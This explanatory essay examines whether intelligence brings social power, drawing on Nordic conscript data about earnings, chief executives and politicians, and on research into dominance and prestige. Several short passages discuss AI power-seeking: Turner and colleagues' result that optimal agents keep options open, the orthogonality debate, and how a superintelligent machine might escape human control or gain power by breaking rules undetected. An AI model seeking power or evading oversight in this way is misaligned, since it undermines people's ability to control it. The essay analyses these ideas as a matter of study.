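# Does greater intelligence bring social power? Status, signalling and self-deception

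## What intelligence and power mean, and why the link is disputed

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems. Social power is the ability to get other people to do, allow or believe things they otherwise would not. People have long asked whether intelligence brings social power in human societies. The question now also has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that reasons better than people might end up with power over them.

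People who think intelligence obviously brings power tend to start with animals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes our dominance over other species to a few capabilities that only human brains have. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. People who doubt the link tend to start with human society, where the cleverest people do not rule everyone else. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, observes that Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world. The essay also argues that even the animal evidence is patchy, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them.

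Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "intelligence" and "power" in more than one sense, often within a single argument.

### Intelligence as tests measure it

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean the general ability behind performance on cognitive tests. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits. He compared each child's score with those of other children of the same age. Later tests added problems that need no words. In Raven's progressive matrices, the test-taker sees a sequence of shapes and picks the shape that continues the pattern.

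People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this shared tendency *g*, for general intelligence, and a score on a broad test estimates it. Two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), reviewed this history in *Universal Intelligence* and found more agreement than the public quarrels suggest: the scores are stable over time and predict school performance well. Psychologists still argue about whether the tests capture all of intelligence or only part of it, and whether they favour some groups of people.

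IQ, the intelligence quotient, was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 120. Test makers now set the average of a reference population at 100 and fit the other scores to a bell curve, usually with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About one person in six scores above 115, and a little over 2% score above 130. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997), a statement with 52 signatories, gives a figure of about 3% of Americans above 130. Critics have rejected the statement's claims about race, but its description of the scale is standard. Because an IQ is a position within a group of people, someone at 130 does not have 30% more of anything than someone at 100, and it is hard to see what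 an IQ would mean for a machine.

Most of the evidence on intelligence and success in humans consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures follow a straight line. Zero means they have no straight-line relationship. If IQ and some measure of success correlate at 0.3, people one standard deviation above average in IQ will be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in success. If both measures also follow bell curves, the person with the higher IQ in a randomly chosen pair will be the more successful one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about two-thirds. These correlations don't show that intelligence causes success, since well-off parents might raise both a child's test scores and the child's later income.

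The same arithmetic implies that, if the correlation is moderate, the most powerful person is unlikely to be the most intelligent. If power were measured on a scale like the one for IQ, the most powerful person in a group of 30,000 would stand roughly 4 SD above the average in power. If power and IQ correlated at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, that person's expected IQ would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 SD above average, or 118, and more than three thousand people in the group would score higher than that. The fact that the cleverest people do not rule is therefore weak evidence either way, since we would expect it if intelligence gave no advantage and also if it gave a moderate one.

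### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. They wanted a definition that would fit a dog or a robot as well as a person, so it could not be tied to human test norms. They drew it from what existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers had in common. Nearly all of these described an individual dealing with a surrounding world. Most involved succeeding at something, and many stressed learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the world in advance. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, reasoning and planning are among the capacities that produce intelligence, and another kind of agent might get the same result from capacities that humans lack.

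*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still uses this definition as a reference point, alongside a rival from the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Some psychologists had already proposed similar definitions. Robert Sternberg's "successful intelligence" is a person's skill in getting what they want from life, within their own society and culture.

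Defining intelligence through success is a problem because many things besides intelligence bring success. Legg and Hutter, discussing how to test animals, note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a similar problem with people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that the definition had equated intelligence with power, and that by that standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

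Legg and Hutter have a partial defence, because their definition asks for success in a *wide range* of environments, which filters out advantages that belong to only one. Stalin succeeded in one environment, the Soviet state, where he had the police and party machine at his disposal. He might have achieved rather little in a chemistry laboratory, or in a village where nobody had heard of him.

In practice people often don't apply that filter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from a research organisation concerned with future suffering, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, on the grounds that the agents with the greatest such ability, "all things considered", are the most likely to shape the future. But if all things are considered, an army, a fortune or a loyal party counts as part of an agent's intelligence. The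 claim that intelligence brings power is then true by definition, so it gives no information about whether a better reasoner would get more of what they want.

Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence, as skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation of shapes. Whether intelligence is linked to power is then an empirical question, and Patel thinks the link is weak, because the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill. Extreme power, Patel suggests, might even correlate more closely with height than with abstract reasoning. The comparison with height is a guess, and it relies on the most powerful people, among whom even a useful correlation would be hard to see. Still, the narrower definition is the one that makes the question worth asking. A person can have a great capacity to reason, learn and solve problems and still have no power, so we can check how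 often the two occur together.

### Power to and power over

"Power" also has a double meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lays out. One tradition defines power as *power to*, the ability to do things or bring them about. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, which is very close to intelligence in the goal-achieving sense. The other tradition defines power as *power over* other people, which a castaway lacks even with a good toolkit. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some philosophers treat power over as the variety of power to that is exercised on other people,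 while others think the word has two separate meanings.

Social power is power over other people. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes three ways of exercising it, using an example in which Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She can act directly on his interests, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options, by threatening to break his arm unless he talks or by hacking his computer so that his silence no longer protects anything. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Even honest persuasion with sound evidence is a form of power on this account, and whether someone has power is a separate question from whether they use it badly.

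Lazar also suggests measuring power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of that person's life it covers and how many people are subject to it. Small effects on many people can add up. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who could shift every voter by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one voter but a great deal over the result.

Power is distinct from status, authority, wealth and influence. Status is the rank or respect that other people grant someone, whether out of fear (dominance) or out of regard for that person's skill or knowledge (prestige). Authority is a recognised right to decide or give orders. It usually comes with an office, so a junior tax inspector has some but a famous novelist doesn't. Wealth buys goods and labour, and sometimes compliance. Influence is the ability to change what people think or choose without orders or payment. Any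 of these can be a source of social power, and Patel attributes power much more to authority and trust than to clever scheming. But they don't always go together, and the differences are often large enough to affect what the evidence shows. Researchers can seldom observe power itself, so they record income, occupation, elected office or who emerges as leader of a group. A correlation between IQ and income, for example, is only indirect evidence about power.

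*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "power to" mathematically, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in nearly the same words, but the two definitions measure different things. On this view, power is how good an agent's options are, and intelligence is how well the agent uses them. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that always chooses perfectly, and measure the power of its position by averaging the best result it could get from there under each of many possible goals. Suppose every state of the world is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. The second agent has more power because it has more options, although it is no more intelligent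 than the first.

### Three questions that people run together

Even with both terms defined, "does intelligence bring power?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

The question can be about individuals within one society, who have much the same language, technology and laws to draw on. It is then whether better reasoners end up with a larger share of the influence. Studies that follow people from a cognitive test to their later income or office bear on this.

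Whether intelligence brings power can be a question about groups, as it is when humans are compared with gorillas. AI Impacts asks the reader to picture a genius in the Stone Age and an average person in 21st-century America. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of that difference came from the intelligence of the many people who lived in between, who shared and accumulated what they learned, and some came from large-scale coordination. A single human without any of this would not dominate much. Human dominance over other species therefore shows what a species can do when it accumulates knowledge, but it leaves open how far one exceptional mind could get against a society of slightly less intelligent ones.

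Another question is whether an intelligent agent wants power, which is different from being able to get it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which would mean that intelligence alone guarantees neither ambition nor kindness. The opposing argument is that power is useful whatever one wants. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised agents, showing that in many simple environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, think that people who talk of power-hungry machines are projecting a human drive onto things that need not have it.

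Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe also switches between the two senses of intelligence. In their view, the claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control requires *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the claim that it might have any goal requires merely *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to serve a goal without reflecting on it. A chess program has instrumental intelligence and knows nothing beyond the board. An agent with general intelligence, they say, could reflect on a monstrous goal and give it up, as people sometimes do.

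The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that reflection needs a standard, and the only standard such an agent has is the goal it already holds. A machine built to make paperclips will decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it will nearly always keep its original goal. Häggström admits that his reply does not fully rule out one possibility, which is that objective moral truths exist and a sufficiently intelligent agent might both discover them and be moved by them.

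## How well measured intelligence predicts income, office and leadership

Nordic armies have the best records for checking whether better reasoners end up with more money and higher positions than others in their society. For decades Sweden, Finland and Norway conscripted most of their young men and gave them intelligence tests. Researchers have matched the scores to tax records, company registers and election lists. The men took the tests at around 18 to 20, before most of them had careers, so success at work can't have raised their scores.

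The Swedish test covers reasoning, word meanings, spatial problems and technical understanding. Scores run from 1 to 9, and each step is half an SD. A psychologist also interviews conscripts and scores them on the same scale for traits such as persistence, emotional stability, social maturity and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers call the interview score non-cognitive ability, or sometimes leadership ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Swedish office-holders, reports a correlation of 0.34 between the two scores. Some of that correlation may arise because interviewers see the test result before they meet the conscript.

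These records cover almost no women. They also come from rich, fairly equal countries with strong public services, and the results might differ elsewhere.

### Income

Researchers agree that men with higher intelligence scores earn more on average, but they disagree about whether this holds among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the average test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at different wage levels. Scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers suspected family resources or luck decide who earns extraordinary wages.

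A month later, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records and found no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners. In both countries the average score is roughly flat across the lowest-paid 40% and then climbs, but among the best-paid tenth the Finnish curve gets steeper. Finnish men at the 90th percentile of earnings rank, on average, at about the 68th percentile on the test, and men in the top 1% rank at about the 80th. In that top 1%, 29% had the highest possible test score.

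We should expect some steepening from an ordinary correlation. On a bell curve, the 50th and 60th percentiles are only 0.25 SD apart, while the 90th and 99th are more than 1 SD apart, so a steady relationship will bend upwards near the top of a chart that spaces percentiles evenly. The Swedish plateau is therefore the unexpected result.

Terviö's paper is a first draft, labelled "very preliminary" on its title page, and its Finnish wage data were top-coded. The statistics office had replaced each wage in the top 1% with the median wage of that group, which affected almost 90% of the yearly wages of men in the top percentile. The draft therefore can't show whether the top 0.1% of earners are cleverer than the rest of the top 1%. But top-coding would tend to flatten the curve, so it is unlikely to explain why Terviö found a steeper one.

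The Swedish sample is also narrower than it sounds. *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige* (2023), a post on the blog Wash Park Prophet, quotes the paper's account of how the sample was built. The researchers started with 670,203 men who entered full-time work between 1991 and 2003, and kept the 59,387 who had taken the compulsory test and whom they could follow for eleven years around the age of 40. The top 1% of that group is about 590 men, whereas Terviö had more than 3,000 in every percentile.

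Terviö then worked with two other economists, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, on *Steeper at the Top*, a larger, peer-reviewed study published in the same journal as the Swedish paper. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes over 350,000 men in Finland and over 350,000 in Norway. The results were very similar in the two countries, and in both, scores rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1% scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores.

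Large samples from two countries now contradict the plateau found in a smaller Swedish sample. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, also describes two analyses of Swedish conscripts that show little sign of a ceiling, since the link between ability and earnings was fairly stable across the distribution. Those analyses measured how much earnings rise with ability scores, which is slightly different from measuring how intelligent high earners are. The plateau is probably peculiar to Sweden or to that sample, but nobody has explained it. Terviö considered whether Swedish top earners take more of their income as capital gains, which wage data miss, or whether future top earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test, and found neither explanation convincing.

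Both sides agree that in all three countries, the best-paid 1% of men score only about 1 SD above a typical man, and about one man in six scores higher than that.

How much ability raises pay also changes over time. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) followed half a million Finnish men and found that, for those in their late thirties, the pay advantage of cognitive skill shrank between 2001 and 2015 while the advantage of non-cognitive skill grew. The shift presumably came from changes in what employers would pay for rather than in the men's abilities.

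### Running a company

A well-paid surgeon may give orders to very few people, while a chief executive can hire, fire, close a factory or buy a rival. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish records on 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom 26,000 ran a company between 2004 and 2010. They compared the chief executives with the other men on cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height.

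Chiefs of small companies scored about half a standard deviation above average in both cognitive and non-cognitive ability. Chiefs of large companies, those with assets above $1.3 billion, scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the small-company chiefs. The median large-company chief scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92% in non-cognitive ability. He was also taller than 74% of men.

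Adams and colleagues combined the three traits by weighting each one by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. Non-cognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. The median large-company chief was in the top 5% on the combined measure. Height was a weaker predictor than cognitive ability for Swedish chief executives, contrary to Dwarkesh Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate more closely with height than with abstract reasoning. By the study's conversion, one extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

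Being in the top 5% is far too common to explain who becomes chief of a large company. More than 60,000 of the men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief. Some of them had become doctors or engineers and may never have wanted to run a company. But about 18,000 were managers in business, more than 100 times the number of large-company chiefs. Some of these managers surely did not want the top job, and Adams and colleagues accept that preferences are hard to measure. They doubt that so many people would turn the job down, and suggest that experience, connections and early luck explain much of who gets it.

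The pay figures are consistent with this. The median large-company chief earned more than 99.9% of the population. In a regression comparing people of the same age in the same year, large-company chiefs earned about 12 times as much as people outside the elite professions. After Adams and colleagues took the three traits into account, the ratio was still 9.7. They measure the pay premium in logarithms, where it fell from 2.53 to 2.27, so they describe the traits as explaining about a tenth of it. On their own, the traits account for a chief earning about 1.3 times as much as other people. The same traits explain more of the premium for doctors, lawyers and engineers, between 23% and 29%.

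Among the chiefs, those with better traits ran larger companies and earned more. Adams and colleagues checked whether very high intelligence might be a handicap by splitting the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each. A straight line fitted the pay data well except at the very lowest scores. The lack of any sign of a ceiling among Swedish chief executives is another reason to doubt a general Swedish plateau. But the three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in pay and 7% of the variation in company size. They explained even less of how chiefs behaved in the job, such as how much their companies borrowed.

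Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They are plainly right that good traits are not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong if taken literally for cognitive ability, because 31% of the large-company chiefs scored 6 or lower on the nine-point scale, as did 75% of all men. A modest score makes the job much less likely without ruling it out. Some people also reach the top with less competition. Chiefs who had founded or inherited a family firm scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chiefs of non-family firms.

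### Winning office

Economists had reasons to expect that politics would attract less able people, because a clever person usually gives up more income by leaving another career and can leave governing to others. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with records on more than 200,000 people who ran for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010.

They found the opposite. Across six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average cognitive score rose from 5.1 among all men to 5.6 among candidates who failed to win a council seat, 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament (MPs). The interview scores followed the same pattern, from 5.3 among all men to 6.8 among MPs. The MPs' cognitive scores were 0.84 SD above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 113.

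Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workers, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that people commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary MP. Yet mayors score slightly lower than MPs on intelligence tests. Intelligence is associated with political power in these data, but ranking politicians by test score doesn't quite put them in order of power.

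Family wealth or background can't fully explain why politicians score higher than the population. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings, using brothers for the military scores. The gap between councillors and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the whole population. The incomes of councillors' fathers were also almost perfectly typical of the country, although MPs' fathers were somewhat better off. This is good evidence that individual ability matters, or at least something that goes with it. Brothers can differ in ambition, health and schooling as well as in reasoning, and a comparison of test scores can't separate these.

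The study also compares politicians with other professions, using data from 2011 alone, so the politicians' scores differ slightly from the averages above.

| Group | Cognitive score (1–9) | Leadership score (1–9) | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
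| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

The doctors are the cleverest group by a wide margin, followed by the academic economists, but neither group runs the country. The people who run large organisations have slightly lower test scores than the professors but higher interview scores. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result from the study by Keuschnigg and colleagues, in which differences in prestige among doctors, professors, judges, MPs and other high-status occupations were unrelated to cognitive ability.

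Career choice explains part of this. Someone with a very high score can become a doctor, a secure and well-paid job, and may not want to serve on a council. The table therefore can't show how the doctors would have done in politics if they had tried. It does suggest that existing societies don't push their best reasoners towards the positions with the most power over other people.

Sweden is also an unusually favourable place for able candidates, because parties there move the more able ones up their lists and pay most of the campaign costs. The link between intelligence and winning office might be weaker in countries where candidates need a fortune or a famous name.

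### Leading a group

Most people who lead others are not chief executives or MPs. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples covering many kinds of leader, including people who emerged as leaders in small groups and people rated by others on how well they led. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21. The estimate rose to 0.27 when they also corrected for the narrow range of ability in many samples, which makes correlations look smaller. They concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than earlier researchers had thought.

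Appearances may account for part of even this modest figure. Judge and colleagues found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people *seemed* to others than with their scores on written tests. They also found support for a theory that a leader's intelligence helps mainly when the leader is giving directions and is not under stress. A committee chair who only collects other people's views has less use for intelligence, and a leader under stress may fall back on habit. The relationship may also not be a straight line. In *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) found that ratings of leaders rise with IQ only up to a point.

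### Why people at the top are only moderately clever

An average IQ of 113 among MPs is consistent with intelligence mattering in politics. If intelligence and power are moderately correlated, the most powerful person in a large group will usually be only moderately clever, and so will the average member of an elite.

Suppose that ability and success both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. Choose the most successful fraction *p* of the population, and let *z* be the cutoff that they have to exceed, in standard deviations. Their average ability is then

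average ability = *r* × φ(*z*) / *p*

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. The term φ(*z*)/*p* is how far above average the chosen people are in *success*. Multiplying by *r* converts this into ability.

For the top 0.1% in success, the cutoff is 3.09 SD and the height of the normal curve there is 0.00337. Dividing that height by 0.001 gives their average success, 3.37 SD above the mean. If *r* is 0.3, their ability is on average 0.3 × 3.37 = 1.01 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 115. Their abilities vary nearly as much as everyone else's, so about one in seven would have a below-average IQ. Even the most successful person in a million would have an expected IQ of only about 122.

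In this example, ability helps at every level. A person with an IQ of 100 has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of reaching the top 0.1%, rising to 1 in 580 at an IQ of 115, 1 in 220 at 130 and 1 in 90 at 145. Someone at 145 is about eighteen times as likely to get there as an average person, but people at 145 or above are so rare that they fill only about 2% of the places at the top. Most of the places go to the much larger number of moderately clever people who had other advantages.

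We can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate a correlation from a group's typical score. The figures from Adams and colleagues imply that roughly 145 of the 1.3 million men were large-company chiefs, or one in 9,000. If we treat these men as the top of a single scale of business success, their typical IQ of 114 implies a correlation of about 0.24 between IQ and success. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for non-cognitive ability. Sweden has 349 MPs in an adult population of about seven million, and their scores imply a correlation of about 0.20 between cognitive ability and political success. These estimates are crude, because becoming an MP is not really a matter of scoring highest on one scale. Even so, the two for cognitive ability are close to the 0.21 to 0.27 that Judge and colleagues found by a different method.

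The assumption of bell curves matters most at the extreme. If luck varies more than ability, with a few people getting enormous windfalls but nobody being enormously clever, the most extreme successes will mostly be people who got lucky. Oikofuge's blog essay on the Swedish plateau, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, discusses a model of this kind. In such a model, average ability can level off or even fall at the very top, even though every extra point of ability still improves a person's chances. So even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that ability stops being useful above €60,000 a year.

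### Minds far outside the human range

These human data don't show how much advantage a far more intelligent mind would have, though people use them to argue both ways. Some argue that its advantage might be modest, because clever people gain only a modest advantage over others. Others argue that its advantage might keep growing, because greater ability seems to help even at the top of the human range.

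We can't use the line with *r* = 0.3 to predict the success of a mind 10 SD above the human average. An IQ only ranks someone against other people, and the line comes from people who nearly all fall within 3 SD of the average. The military scale is even coarser at the top, since its highest score, 9, covers the best 4% of men and so includes both a man with an IQ of 127 and one with an IQ of 160. Extending the line anyway would give an expected success 3 SD above average, roughly the level of the top person in 740, which is that of a prosperous executive and far below that of a ruler of the world.

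The correlation between intelligence and success also depends on how much people differ in intelligence. Humans have similar brains and lifespans and the same 24 hours in a day, and most people in the Nordic data went through similar schools. When people differ only moderately in ability, differences in family, health, ambition and luck can easily matter more. If some people were vastly more capable than others, ability might explain much more of who succeeds. A correlation within a group also doesn't measure the effect of larger differences between groups. A biologist might find that problem-solving ability hardly predicts rank within a troop of gorillas, but could not infer from this what happens to gorillas when humans want their forest.

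Competition also limits the rewards of intelligence. A Swedish board that wants a clever chief executive can choose from tens of thousands of people as clever as the last one, so it pays little extra for cleverness and bases its choice on other things. A mind with abilities that nobody else had would not face this competition. Whether it would become powerful depends on whether there are valuable things that only such a mind could do. We can't learn that from records of people who are all fairly close in ability.

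Finally, other people decide who gets almost all the positions in these studies. Boards appoint chief executives, parties rank candidates and voters elect them. The studies therefore measure how far ability helps someone win approval under existing rules. They contain very little about gaining power by inventing a new weapon, breaking the rules without getting caught, or doing so much useful work that others come to depend on it. A single person can rarely do any of these things on a large scale, so even with perfect records of Swedish careers, we would learn little about a mind that could.

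## How groups choose whom to follow

An able person who wants power usually needs other people's consent. According to an old argument, intelligence should help a person win that consent, because our ancestors became intelligent by competing with one another.

### Intelligence and social competition

Biologists used to assume that primates became clever by solving practical problems, such as getting at food, remembering safe places and, in our own ancestors' case, making tools. On this view, complex societies were a by-product of technical skill. Byrne's (2018) history of the idea describes some early dissenters. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the manoeuvring of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might favour greater intelligence. Alison Jolly made a similar suggestion in 1966 about lemurs, which have busy social lives but seemed very bad at handling objects.

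*The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) opens with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly had inspectors search America's scrapyards for Model T parts that never failed. The kingpins always had years of life left in them, so Ford ordered worse ones. Humphrey expected natural selection to remove excess capacity in the same way. He reasoned that if an ape is much cleverer than it needs to be to find fruit, it must use the extra intelligence for something else, and he proposed that this was dealing with other apes. An animal can gain by exploiting and outmanoeuvring its companions, who are trying to do the same to it. Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this ability "Machiavellian intelligence" in a 1988 book and argued that even when primates cooperate, they usually do it to beat a rival.

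Even if the hypothesis is right, the cleverest member of a group won't necessarily rise to the top rank, because its rivals are descended from the same successful schemers. Selection for manipulating others also favours those who see through manipulation, so a whole species can become cleverer while its members gain no advantage over one another. The hypothesis might explain why humans are intelligent, but it does little to explain which humans others will follow. Besides competing, humans share food, teach one another and talk, all of which give them reasons to value an able companion.

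### Dominance and prestige

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) proposed that dominance, which is status gained through fear, and prestige, which is status gained through respect, are separate routes to high rank. Both can exist in the same group.

Dominance is the older route, and humans share it with many other animals. Biologists explain it with the Hawk-Dove game, which Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe in their review *Dominance in Humans*. Suppose two animals want the same piece of food, worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 10. If both fight and are evenly matched, each gets −3 on average. If one fights and the other backs off, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, they share the food and get 2 each. An animal that expects its opponent to fight therefore does better by giving way. When every pair in a group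 has settled who gives way to whom, the group has a pecking order, a term that comes from research on chickens in the 1920s.

The animals need some way to decide who wins. Size and past fights are obvious candidates, but the game also has stable solutions in which the winner is the first to arrive, the older animal, or the one with the higher-ranking mother. A hierarchy can therefore last even if the animals at the top aren't better at anything.

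Among people, the threat is often to someone's job or reputation. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, a very successful executive who ran the Ford Motor Company through angry outbursts and humiliation. When subordinates contradicted him, he reminded them that his name was on the building.

Prestige depends on people learning from each other. People get most of their skills from others, since copying takes less effort than trial and error. Copying a good hunter works better than copying a bad one, so natural selection would have favoured people who chose well whom to copy. Many people want to be close enough to a good hunter to watch, but the hunter's time is limited, so they compete for access by listening, doing favours and giving way in arguments. The hunter gets influence in return, without threatening anybody.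 People often come to share the hunter's opinions, and even when they disagree they may go along to stay in favour.

A newcomer who can't yet tell good hunting from bad can follow the person everyone else is watching. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) describes an experiment in which people designed a virtual artefact and could look at other people's designs. They preferred to view and copy the designs that others had supposedly looked at longest, although the experimenters had made up the viewing times. Because attention attracts more attention, someone can have more prestige than their skill justifies.

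On this theory, intelligence should help mainly through prestige, because it makes it easier to acquire skills and knowledge that others want. But intelligence brings prestige only if it produces something that other people value and can recognise. A brilliant reasoner may have no prestige at all among companions who need a good boat-builder.

### Who gains influence in small groups

Before Cheng and colleagues tested the theory, researchers disagreed about whether intimidation brings influence in human groups. Some argued that groups grant influence only to people who seem competent, generous and committed. Others thought human rank was based on threats and toughness, much as it is in other animals.

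Cheng and colleagues put students who had never met into same-sex groups. Each student first worked alone, ranking a list of items, such as rope, matches and parachutes, by how useful they would be on the moon. The group then discussed the list and agreed on a joint ranking. Afterwards the students rated one another for dominance, prestige, influence and likeability. The researchers also asked outsiders to judge influence from video recordings, and measured how closely each student's own ranking matched the group's.

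Students rated high in dominance and those rated high in prestige both had more influence on all three measures. Their companions liked the prestigious students and disliked the dominant ones, so popularity can't explain both effects. In a second study, an eye tracker showed that people watching clips of the discussions looked more at both kinds of student.

The measure based on the group's ranking is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who had influence. But the prestige score records whether companions respected someone's abilities, and the students had known one another only for the length of one task. The experiment shows that a person can gain influence by seeming able, but not how often the people who seemed able really were.

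Strangers may also tolerate a bully for an hour but not for a term. In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed 263 students in 66 randomly assigned groups for a 16-week semester. Each group worked on a project worth 30% of the final grade, and its members rated one another in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16. The ratings of rank covered things like who led the group, who held people's attention and who seemed self-confident.

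In week 2, rank correlated with both prestige (0.32) and dominance (0.20), each after allowing for the other. Over the following weeks, students who gained prestige went on to gain rank (estimate 0.33, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.66), while the effect of dominance was smaller and unclear (0.12, interval −0.09 to 0.38). These intervals overlap so much that the study can't rule out a lasting effect of dominance, and Redhead and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The difference was clearer in averages over the whole semester, where a student's rank correlated with prestige at 0.78 and hardly at all with dominance.

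Dominance may not fade everywhere. These students were equals who could not sack one another and could do little else to hurt one another. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to last longer where aggression is normal, where a group is at war, or where someone's official position comes with the power to punish.

The study also found that rank raised later prestige more than prestige raised later rank. A student who took charge early would tend to look more talented a few weeks later. Some of this may be a halo effect, because the same companions made both sets of ratings. But if the effect of rank is even partly real, a correlation between someone's standing and their reputation for ability is poor evidence that the ability came first.

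Brand and Mesoudi tested whether prestige goes to people who know more. They recruited 30 groups of five people who already knew one another from Cornwall, in south-west England, including sports clubs, bands, chess clubs and businesses. The participants' average age was 46. Each person answered 40 quiz questions alone, such as how much a camel weighs or which language a word came from. Each group then answered the same questions together, with £500 for the best group. Finally, everyone rated the other members of their group and voted in secret for one member to play a bonus round for another £500.

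Members with more influence over the quiz discussion got higher ratings for both prestige and dominance, as in the student experiments. But people who scored well on the quiz had no more prestige than those who scored badly. Older and more likeable members had more prestige, as did people who already mattered in the group, such as the team captain or the administrator.

In the vote, by contrast, groups tended to nominate their best scorers, even though nobody had seen the individual scores. By the study's estimates, four more correct answers roughly doubled a person's odds of being nominated, even among members who had seemed equally influential. Prestige and dominance made no clear difference. However, groups were less likely to nominate a woman than a man with the same score.

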